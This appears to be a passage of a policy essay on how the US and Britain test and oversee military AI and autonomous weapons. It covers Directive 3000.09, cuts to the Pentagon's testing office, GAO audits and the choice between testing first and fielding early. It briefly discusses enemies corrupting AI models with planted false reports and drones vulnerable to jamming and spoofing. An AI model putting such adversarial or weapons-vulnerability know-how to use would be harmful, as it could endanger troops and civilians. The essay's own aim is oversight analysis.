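The directive doesn't give a number for sufficient confidence. One official might accept 22 flights without a failure and another might demand 299, and both could claim to be following the policy.

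Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The department's research chief joins them for the first decision, and its acquisition chief for the second.

Semi-autonomous weapons need testing but are exempt from this senior review. The same is true of autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. An air-defence system like Patriot could qualify. The exemption is sensible when a crew has seconds to stop a missile, but crews were supervising Patriot when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

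An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers them. This rule is similar to the expiry conditions that Richard and colleagues propose. In principle, the three officials could have to review a drone again because an enemy has a new jammer. But someone would first have to decide that the jammer was different enough to require a review, and a service in a hurry has a reason to avoid one.

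The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The general duty to test still applies, but a waiver removes the need for approval from three people who could have withheld it until they saw the test results.

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so much of the military's AI falls outside it. It doesn't apply to unarmed drones or to software such as Maven that helps people choose targets. A spoofed reconnaissance drone that gives an artillery battery the wrong coordinates can kill civilians just as a spoofed attack drone can, but the directive covers only the attack drone.

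### The rapid routes

The directive requires appropriate operational testing "regardless of acquisition pathway", so a service must still test weapons it buys through the middle tier of acquisition. But the test office approves test plans only for major programmes and others on its oversight list. The law doesn't name middle-tier programmes among those the office must oversee, so for most of them the service that wants the weapon also judges whether the testing was adequate.

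By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to a GAO audit reported by Military Times (2026). Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told the auditors that the services might use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire testing requirements.

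That is a fear about motives, and a service could also choose the middle tier because it is quicker. It is also unclear how many of the other 95 or so efforts need an outside check. A drone that picks its own targets probably needs one, unlike a new radio mast. But the Pentagon is using these routes more, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), so the number of weapons without that check is likely to grow unless the office adds them to its list.

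The department's general testing policies also lag behind good practice in product development, which includes involving testers early, testing repeatedly and asking users for feedback throughout. In December 2025, GAO found that the policies for urgent purchases and for software contained some of these practices, but the policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not. A drone maker could follow the middle-tier policy and still not test its drone with soldiers or against jamming until late in the programme, when changes cost more.

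### Legal reviews and British policy

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain has ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but Department of Defense policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

Article 36 doesn't tell states how to test a weapon, and no international body checks their legal reviews. But a lawyer often can't determine whether a weapon is lawful without test results. The law forbids weapons that forces cannot direct at a military target. Suppose a drone hits its target vehicle nine times in ten without interference, but heads for a village when it receives a false position. The lawyer needs to know how easily an enemy could cause this and how often the crew would notice in time.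 If nobody has flown the drone with false navigation signals, the lawyer has to guess or restrict its use.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main policy on military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The policy treats testing as part of managing an AI system's risks throughout the system's life. It applies to AI across the ministry, including systems that aren't weapons, whereas Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons with autonomous functions, including those without AI.

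The American directive would cover a simple munition that homes in on whichever radar switches on, but JSP 936 would not, because the munition contains no learned model. Target-recognition software for analysts would come under JSP 936 but not the directive. A country that wanted to cover both would need a rule based on the harm a mistake could cause, whatever the technology.

For the invented drone, the rules apply as follows:

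| Rule | Does it cover the drone? | Who can set it aside? |
|---|---|---|
| US law on operational testing | Only if the programme counts as major, or the test office adds it | Congress, by changing the law |
| Directive 3000.09, realistic testing | Yes | The department, by changing the directive |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Only if the drone can select its own targets | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent need |
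| US legal review | Yes | The directive's urgent-need waiver does not reach it |
| Article 36 review | Yes, if Britain buys it | Nobody, while Britain remains in the treaty |
| JSP 936 | Yes, if Britain buys it | The Ministry of Defence, by changing the policy |

### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The order put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave and ended its contractor support within seven days. According to the order, the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

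Staff cuts can't account for most of that saving. If each of the 96 abolished civilian posts cost $250,000 a year, abolishing them would save $24 million a year. The rest would have to come from contracts and other spending, including work the office relied on. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, managed the department's raw test data under one of these contracts. When the work stopped, the office's staff lost access to the data for about two months.

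Reports of how many people the office lost vary because they count different things:

| What the source counts | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76 per cent |
| Civilian posts that were filled | 106 | 30 | 72 per cent |
| Civilians and military staff together | 94 | 45 | 52 per cent |

The first row comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), released on 30 June, and the second from Breaking Defense's coverage of that audit, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Press reports gave the figure of 94 when Hegseth issued the order. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) lists 82 civilians and 12 military staff.

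The two sources still give different numbers for the civilians actually at work, 106 and 82. One count may have included civilians on loan from the services, whom the order sent back, but neither source explains the difference.

The office has since recovered a little. GAO counted 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, whereas the order's total of 45 included military posts too. Posts for testing cyber defences were back to nine, from ten before the cut. Posts for land warfare, which oversee testing of the Army's tanks, rifles, artillery and ground robots, had fallen from 19 to four and recovered only to five.

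### A shorter list

The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. POGO's fact sheet, *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, compares the lists of 8 May and 31 July 2025 and reports a fall from 251 to 152. Its figures are lower because it counts only programmes flagged for operational testing. The Army's new rifle, the XM7, stayed on the full list but dropped out of POGO's count because the office stopped overseeing its operational tests but continued to oversee its live-fire tests.

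GAO found that some programmes were removed because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the staff cuts don't explain every removal. In the remaining cases, the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary, and a shortage of staff could have affected those decisions. GAO's totals don't show how many programmes were removed for each reason.

The list of programmes shrank, but the number of posts shrank proportionally more. In fiscal 2024 the office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post. With 173 programmes and the 45 posts it had in January 2026, it had almost four. This is only a rough measure of workload, because some posts are administrative and a submarine takes more work than a radio.

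### What the auditors found

GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Action officers said they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO also found gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing.

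An officer who used to oversee armoured vehicles might now have to approve a test plan for jamming attack drones. If the plan called for "strong jamming" on 36 flights, the officer might not think to ask how old the jammers are, though a jamming specialist probably would.

The office may also find it harder to win arguments with the services over whether a test was hard enough, because its deputies are now less senior. Its deputy directors used to hold a rank roughly equivalent to a two-star general's, but the reorganisation abolished those posts and gave the work to more junior staff on top of their existing jobs. The director told GAO that he was trying to make the deputies' posts more senior.

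GAO found that the cuts increased the risk of faulty weapons reaching troops, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. Much of its evidence comes from action officers, who have an interest in restoring their office but are also best placed to know which tests nobody has time to review. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, partly because only a year has passed since the cuts and partly because the office that would document faults now has fewer people to look for them.

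When Hegseth announced the cuts, a former senior defence official told Defense One that a smaller test office was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services run the tests and write the first evaluations. The official would have worried more about a change in testing standards (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*).

This is a fair point about faults the services already look for, such as a drone catching fire in its crate. It is less convincing about weapons a service badly wants, as the Army's more favorable assessment of the Sergeant York suggests.

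### Reports behind a login

On 30 July 2026 the test office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the government issues only after a background check. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

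Publishing a weapon's weaknesses carries a real risk, because an enemy planner who read that a shell had trouble with GPS jamming would know to try jamming first. But foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to download the older reports, and POGO (2026) has since put an archive of them online, so the restriction will protect new findings much better than old ones.

It also leaves everyone else with less information. The public record of Excalibur's jamming tests before the war in Ukraine comes from these reports, as does the test office's account of how few jammers American ranges have. Without them, a journalist who learned that a new drone was failing in combat would struggle to find out whether anyone had tested it against jamming.

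Congress may have a legal objection. In a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross quote the law that governs the test office. If an annual report is classified or controlled, the director must also give Congress an unclassified version that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls". That wording concerns what Congress receives, but Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office also has a legal duty to publish its annual reports online.

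The department had previously taken these reports off its website for a short time after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it still gave printed copies to news organisations.

### New orders in 2026

Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda that the department issued on 9 January 2026, meant to make the armed forces "AI-first" and to adopt AI at wartime speed. The strategy created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also set a target of deploying new AI models within 30 days of their release.

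The board can't waive the operational test of a major programme, because Congress wrote that requirement into law. But most of the detailed rules for testing AI are not in statute. Manual 5000.101 is department policy, so the board could in principle waive parts of it. How much the strategy weakens testing will depend on what the board waives. The board might focus on duplicate forms and slow network approvals, which few testers would want to keep.

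The 30-day target is harder to reconcile with the manual, which does not yet cover generative AI. An office that adopts a new language model within a month of its release would therefore have no procedures from the manual to follow. Thirty days may be enough to check whether the model summarises supply reports accurately, but it is very little time to find out how the model behaves when an enemy has planted false reports among the real ones.

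On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, pointed out that the memorandum also told the Pentagon to preserve the chain of command. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how the department would limit the risks if the revision compressed testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

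The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. The requirements described above are those of the 2023 edition. A revision that only removed a duplicate signature would leave the evidence as it is. Deleting the words about adaptive adversaries would do much more damage, because a service could then satisfy the directive with tests on an empty range. In 2025, the former official considered this kind of change more serious than the staff cuts.

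Definitions matter almost as much, because they determine which weapons need the senior review. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan (2026) argues that updating the definitions would be enough, though people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. For example, a drone might suggest three targets and attack the first one unless the operator objects within five seconds. If the department decides that the operator has selected the target, the drone is semi-autonomous and does not need the review.

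Hegseth has gone further with systems that shoot down drones. In a memo signed on 28 September, he allowed interim approvals when testing suggests the risk is low or manageable, and asked lawyers to finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. He also barred the services from repeating each other's safety reviews of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists these measures. The department issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

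Sharing test results makes sense when the conditions match. If the Navy has shown that an interceptor's warhead is safe to store, the Army gains little by proving it again. Jamming results are less transferable, because a ship at sea and a platoon in a wood may face different interference. The memo applies its rule to the same "use case", so its effect on jamming tests depends on whether officials count these settings as one use case or two.

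### Ten AI projects

In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

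A team that looks hard for risks will usually find some, so the six teams that identified risks aren't necessarily running the worst projects. It would be worth asking the other four how they looked. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets, and some projects were still at an early stage.

The sample is also too small to describe the whole department. Four of the ten projects had requirements that didn't match the tenets, but even if GAO had picked the ten at random, the share among all projects could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

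The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said they were not a formal instruction. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, though, some of the same duties are department policy. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to monitor these weapons so that they notice when a change in the design or the surroundings calls for more testing. If any of the three officials who didn't know about monitoring was building such a weapon, that official was unsure about something the directive requires.

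The division that helps the teams apply the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. GAO found that the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

### A command that might test its own drones

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the command, and a date of 1 October 2027 for it to begin limited operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command needs legislation but that, according to the memo, the Secretary could delegate existing powers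 if Congress did not act.

*Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, suggests that the president could create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. It adds that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may still require legislation, and that the Senate would have to confirm the commander.

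Under the department's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, one office already directs the development, purchase and fielding of small drones, uncrewed boats and ground robots for the whole department. It does not manage current major programmes, which are the ones whose operational tests the law requires the test office to oversee. Most of what this office manages will therefore get an independent check only if the test office chooses to add it to its oversight list.

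The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing. This could improve the tests, because a command that works with drones every day would probably have better jammers than an ordinary unit and know more about current enemy methods. But its commander would be responsible for getting drones to troops quickly, and would have to explain any test that delayed delivery. Senator Pryor's complaint about students grading their own exams would apply too, unless the command's testers reported to someone other than the commander.

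The House had not adopted this provision when the National Law Review article appeared, so it may not be in the final act. Even if it is, the test office could still put the command's drones on its oversight list. How much the office could do after that would depend on its staff and funding.

The 2026 authorisation act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the test office to do its duties. For 2027, the administration asked for a total defence budget of $1.5 trillion but proposed cutting the test office's budget by two thirds, according to Lebanon24's summary of an article in Responsible Statecraft. How much would remain depends on the starting point, because the 2025 order had already cut the office's budget by almost 80 per cent. If the two thirds came on top of that cut, about 7 per cent of the original budget would remain. If the proposal measured the cut from the original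 budget, a third would remain, which would be a partial recovery.

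## Is it better to test first or to field early and learn in combat?

In November 2025 Hegseth told officials and defence companies that he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Acquisition risk is the chance that the department buys something that wastes money or works badly. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail in a mission or die in it. According to the transcript in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*, he argued that troops gain far more from an "85% solution" today than from a perfect weapon that is "endlessly undergoing testing". He promised to remove "excessive testing oversight", along with other rules that slow contracts. Defence Connect's *‘Too slow, too bureaucratic, and too focused on compliance’* reported him as saying that the department would have failed if troops died because their equipment took too long to arrive.

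Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on which 15 per cent of the requirements is missing. An attack drone that meets 85 of its 100 requirements may lack only a night camera and a few other conveniences, and an infantry company would be glad to have it. If the missing 15 cover jamming, the drone may stop working during an attack, and soldiers then bear the risk that the department accepted when it bought the drone. The department can't tell which kind of drone it has bought without testing it against jamming.

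### The case for speed

An enemy can change its methods faster than testers can write a report. If a radio in Ukraine stays effective for about three months, as Daniel Patt estimated, three months of testing may end just as the enemy stops using the jamming it was tested against. Shanahan says in Air & Space Forces Magazine that an AI model nobody updates during a conflict will become outdated, and that the enemy may corrupt it until it is worse than having no AI.

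Patt's estimate that a new weapon is at its best for about two weeks is a weaker argument for fielding early. Unless the enemy has spies in the factory, it can't start work on a countermeasure until it encounters the weapon, so the two weeks begin with first use, and a month of testing beforehand doesn't shorten them. But if a software bug grounds the weapon for its first ten days at the front, the army loses most of that period.

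An army can afford some mistakes with cheap drones. If it fields 100 drones costing $5,000 each and they all fail, it has lost $500,000 and can try another model next month. The same mistake with the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone that costs roughly $100,000, would cost $10 million. Neither sum includes any casualties among the soldiers who were relying on the drones.

Waiting can also deprive soldiers of a useful weapon. Suppose a company of soldiers carries out 100 missions a month, and a new drone would succeed in 30 per cent of them now or 60 per cent after six months of testing and redesign. If the company has no other weapon for the job, fielding the drone now brings 180 successes in those six months that it would otherwise miss. If it has artillery that succeeds 40 per cent of the time, it would have 240 successes while waiting, and using the drone in place of the artillery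 would reduce that number. The company would do best with both weapons and a rough idea of where each one works, which has to come from a test or a good record of the first missions.

Militaries also learn things in combat that they can't learn on a test range, because the jammers at the front are real and up to date and the crews are exhausted. The weapon that LaPlante sent to Ukraine was first tested under these conditions in combat, where it failed. The Pentagon learned from that failure, but the soldiers who fired the weapon suffered the consequences.

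### What learning in combat requires

According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth concluded from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins a war and that a force needs a system built to adapt. That is a reasonable reading, but adapting takes more than sending drones to the front.

To learn from combat, somebody has to record what happened, or engineers may spend a month designing a new antenna for a drone that was lost because of a loose connector. The maker also has to be able to change the drone quickly. Under the formula Porter and colleagues proposed, a force that needs six months to answer a countermeasure the enemy found in two weeks is vulnerable about 93 per cent of the time. Such a force would learn too slowly to benefit much.

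Learning in combat requires a war that is already under way, which is the hardest requirement for the United States to meet. An army at war can find a flaw in the drones it sent this week and change the ones it orders next week. In peacetime, it may buy all 10,000 of its drones before using any in combat, then discover on the first day of fighting that they share a flaw. The United States can learn some of what it needs from another country's war, but the jamming in Ukraine may differ from what American forces would face in the Pacific, and Ukrainian crews have their own training and habits.

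The Pentagon put speed first in Replicator, a programme begun in 2023 to deliver thousands of autonomous air, land and sea systems by August 2025. It fell short, according to Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some systems were unfinished or only concepts when officials chose them. In exercises, the software often failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles. The Switchblade 600, which the Pentagon had bought widely, struggled under electronic warfare. A Pentagon analysis found that many of the systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed GPS and communications, which is likely in a Pacific war.

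Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, told the Journal that very good things came out of Replicator, although its aims could have been clearer. His view has some merit, because the faults appeared in exercises and analysis before any war in the Pacific, as advocates of early fielding would hope. Manufacturing delays also held the programme back, so it is poor evidence that more testing would have delivered the drones sooner, but it does show that weapons chosen quickly can still be slow to arrive.

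### Letting exercises and combat decide

Project Agincourt is the Pentagon's effort to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote to companies in October 2026 that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut", as MeriTalk reported. Hegseth similarly said the department would use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A country that is not fighting a major war will therefore get most of its evidence from exercises and competitions.

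This plan allows for good testing. West and Strasiser also wrote that "Urgency does not excuse imprecision" and promised to work analytically with operational units, according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. An exercise in which ordinary soldiers fly production drones while a red team jams them with modern equipment is effectively an operational test, but without jamming it is closer to a demonstration. West and Strasiser don't say in the letter when operational testing will begin.

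Competitions with only a few flights per drone can make the winner look better than it is. Suppose ten companies each fly a drone five times, and each drone has a 50 per cent chance of hitting its target on any flight. There is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one drone will hit four or five times. The organisers would then buy a drone that seems to hit at least 80 per cent of the time but really hits half the time. They can avoid this by flying the winner again, perhaps 20 more times under jamming, and judging it only on those flights.

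The organisers may also be judging their own work. The National Law Review predicts that the office West and Strasiser run will handle developmental testing and that a new joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. That task force would have the same conflict of interest as a command that tests its own drones, although its units would also suffer from any fault it missed.

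### Does testing cause the delays?

The most precise figure for delay in Hegseth's speech concerns paperwork. He said that approving a single requirements document often took more than 300 days under a process he was cancelling. The Pentagon has studied the separate question of whether testing itself delays weapons.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011), a memo to the services, reports on two reviews. In the first, the test office examined 40 programmes with significant delays. Testing itself had delayed seven of them, but was never the only or main cause. Problems that testers discovered had delayed 37, and those delays were much longer. Some programmes had both kinds of delay. In the second review, an independent team found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, cost or time.

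The test office had an interest in this result, and its director signed the memo. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, also signed it, and he had no such reason to protect the testers. A more serious objection is that programmes could have avoided many of the 37 delays by not looking for problems, although troops would then have received equipment with those faults. That might have been the better choice when a fault was minor, but the memo doesn't describe how serious the faults were.

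The memo also puts the average cost of operational testing at about 1 per cent of a programme's total cost, excluding test ranges and other infrastructure. That figure comes from 76 programmes of the time and may not apply to cheap drones. Flying the 108 sorties described earlier would use up 108 drones, which would cost $540,000 at $5,000 each. That is about 1 per cent of the purchase price for an army buying 10,000 drones, but more than a fifth for an army buying 500.

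GAO takes a similar view of delay in its December 2025 audit. It calls testing the "canary in the coal mine", because tests often reveal that a programme's plans were unrealistic from the start. The average time major programmes expected to need to deliver a first usable capability rose from 10 years in 2019 to about 12 in 2025. The Department of Defense and the Navy still complained that GAO's draft unfairly blamed testing for delays, and GAO clarified that the delays had several causes. The department sent its complaint in November 2025, the month Hegseth promised to cut testing oversight.

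Skipping tests can also be dangerous. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, an essay on military competition in AI, cites the V-22 Osprey, a crewed aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the programme flew only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. That airflow later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The other 70 tests might have prevented the crash, though nobody can be sure.

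The essay argues that countries are not in an AI arms race, because military spending on AI is too small a share of defence budgets. Believing they are in one could still lead them to cut corners on testing. Shanahan similarly warns that if the United States tells itself it will lose to China unless it fields AI as fast as possible, it will find out on the battlefield that some systems don't work as intended.

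Less testing may delay the use of new weapons. Schmidt and Guertin (2025) argue in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that commanders hesitate to rely on systems whose limits they don't know. A drone that reaches a battalion six months early could sit unused for those six months. Schmidt and Guertin don't measure how often this happens.

### When a test is worth the wait

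A simple rule helps to compare the two choices. Let p be the chance that a weapon has a serious flaw, d the chance that a test finds it in time for someone to fix it, L the loss that fixing it would avoid, and C the cost of the test and the delay. The test is worth the wait if:

p × d × L > C

Suppose an army is buying a stockpile of missiles for a war that may never come. There is a 5 per cent chance of war during the six months that a test would take, and a 20 per cent chance of war later. If the missiles have a serious flaw, discovering it in battle would cost $2 billion, so the expected loss is 20 per cent of that, or $400 million. With a 0.3 chance of a flaw and a 0.7 chance of finding it, the test is worth:

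0.3 × 0.7 × $400 million = $84 million

If fighting for six months without the missiles would cost $600 million, a 5 per cent chance of having to do so has an expected cost of $30 million. The test might cost another $20 million. The total of $50 million is well below $84 million, so the army should test.

If the same army is already at war and considers the same test of the same missiles, the delay costs the full $600 million. The flaw is also certain to matter, so the test is worth 0.3 × 0.7 × $2 billion, or $420 million. That is less than the $620 million cost of the test and the delay, so the army should send the missiles now.

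For cheap drones, the size of the test matters more than whether to test at all. The table adds up the losses under two tests of a batch of 500 drones worth $2.5 million, counting only the drones that the flaw would waste and those that the test would use up. The calculation uses an assumed 0.4 chance that nine sorties would reveal the flaw.

| Case | Value of testing | Cost of testing and delay | Better choice |
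|---|---|---|---|
| Missile stockpile in peacetime | $84 million | $50 million | Test first |
| The same missiles in wartime | $420 million | $620 million | Field now |
| 500 cheap drones, 108 sorties | $525,000 | $540,000 | Not worth the full test |
| 500 cheap drones, nine sorties | $300,000 | $45,000 | Run the small test |

A large stockpile of cheap drones is more like the missiles than the batch of 500. If 10,000 drones run the same software, the 108 sorties still cost $540,000, but one flaw could waste $50 million worth of drones.

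The rule works poorly for weapons that could kill friendly troops. If a drone attacks a friendly vehicle in one encounter out of a hundred, a trial with 20 encounters has only about an 18 per cent chance of revealing the flaw. This low d makes the trial look like poor value, even though the flaw could kill a crew. The army could instead look for the flaw with cheaper simulations and recorded flights, and keep the drone away from friendly vehicles until it has enough of this evidence. Many people would also refuse to put a price on a soldier's life, and they can set a maximum acceptable risk before calculating costs.

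All the inputs are guesses, and an official who wants the weapon quickly can choose a low value for p, the chance of a serious flaw. Working out the break-even value first makes this harder. For the peacetime missiles, the test is worthwhile if p is above about 18 per cent. In the Pentagon's earlier field tests, 14 of 23 experimental projects were not mature enough to move on. A project can be immature without having a dangerous flaw, but that record makes a guess below 18 per cent hard to defend for a new kind of weapon.

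### Fielding in stages

An army can field a drone with one unit before deciding whether to give it to others. For example, it could give 50 drones to one company, with instructions to use them only by day and never within two kilometres of friendly vehicles. After 40 recorded flights, at least half of them under jamming, someone outside the company would decide whether to lift the limits and send drones to other units. The company would keep its artillery, so if the drones turned out to share a flaw, the army would lose 50 of them but the company could still fight. In peacetime, the company could do the same in an exercise with a red team.

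Schmidt and Guertin describe something similar. They would put prototypes alongside proven systems and let front-line units become "living testbeds", as long as the trials are controlled and reversible. A commander can undo a software update or send a drone back to its maker, but not undo an attack on the wrong vehicle, so the limits on which targets a drone may attack should be the last ones lifted.

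Parts of Hegseth's reform would help with this. His November 2025 memo calls for permanent test environments that can quickly certify a modified system, according to Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025). An engineer who changed a drone's radio could then test it against jammers that week instead of waiting months for a range. The accompanying strategy proposes dropping the middle tier of acquisition and investing in more and better test equipment, ranges and people, according to Crowell & Moring's *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy*. The added test capacity would take time to build, but the cuts to the test office have already happened.

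The memo also requires at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme, unless someone grants a waiver. This could reduce common-mode failures, but only if the suppliers use different designs.

The same memo tells officials to reward companies for early delivery and penalise them for delay. A drone maker facing a penalty for late delivery has little reason to ask for another jamming trial just before its deadline. The department could reduce this problem by counting a drone as delivered only after it passes its jamming trials.

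Another middle position is to keep testing throughout a weapon's life. The Defense Science Board (2024) recommended continuous testing to improve how systems perform and continuous assessment of the threats they will face. The threat assessment matters because a drone tested against the same jammer every month can keep passing even after the enemy has changed its methods.

Continuous testing could also become a burden if officials applied it to everything. Josh Wallin of CNAS worries that progress will be slow if the department treats all AI the same. He says software that handles personnel records needs different tests from a weapon. Testers could use the time they save on personnel software to test attack drones.

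### The auditors' thirteen recommendations

In a December 2025 audit, GAO recommended testing earlier and more often to deliver weapons faster. Most of its 13 recommendations are for the Pentagon and each military department to make the same three changes. Testers should help write a programme's acquisition strategy, the plan for developing and buying the weapon. They should test in repeated rounds, using digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular system. They should also have a written agreement on how they will collect users' opinions throughout.

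The audit describes what happens without these changes. Officials in nearly half the programmes GAO examined said they had not asked testers for advice while writing their acquisition strategy. Air Force testers said that getting a company's data and models had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation when the contract didn't require the company to share them. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said testers used to tell a programme what they had found only after signing a report.

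For the invented drone, a tester present when the contract was written could have asked for access to the flight recorder and a digital model of the drone. Soldiers could have tried a rough version in the second month, with a jammer running, and told the company that the warning screen was confusing. Changing the screen then might take an afternoon, but it would take much longer after the company has trained 200 crews.

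The department accepted seven of the recommendations and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which asked it for user agreements, because its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators. GAO replied that this policy was not the same as a process for collecting operators' opinions throughout testing.

The department also asked GAO to estimate the changes' costs and savings, but GAO did not, leaving the department to weigh the costs itself. GAO's case rests on the practices of leading companies, which develop complicated products quickly, but those products don't usually face enemy jamming. Early testing should still expose problems such as a confusing warning screen. It may be less useful for predicting next year's countermeasures, so a drone that went through every round of early testing would still need a red team to test it before the army bought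 it in quantity.

### Anthropic and fully autonomous weapons

In early 2026 Anthropic, which supplies the language model Claude, refused to let the Department of Defense use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying that current models are too unreliable. The department replied that it should be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and that a company should not set limits on military operations.

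Anthropic's claim was about reliability and the department's reply was about authority, so both could be right. An elected government has a much stronger right than a software company to decide how its armed forces fight. But a lawful use can still go wrong, and the department's manual on testing AI would not help officials disprove Anthropic's claim, because it leaves out generative models.

Anthropic has its own interests, since a fatal mistake by Claude would damage its reputation. It also knows more than most outsiders about how its models fail, though less than the department about the conditions those models would face in war. Anthropic's objection doesn't apply to the small recognition model in an attack drone, which does one narrow task and which testers can try against nets and decoys. It also doesn't apply to software that suggests targets to people who then decide whether to strike.

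A staged trial could provide some of the missing evidence. The department could let a model choose targets in an exercise, without connecting it to a weapon, while a red team planted false reports and moved decoys. Analysts would count how often the model chose a friendly or civilian vehicle and compare that with how often a human crew did so using the same information.
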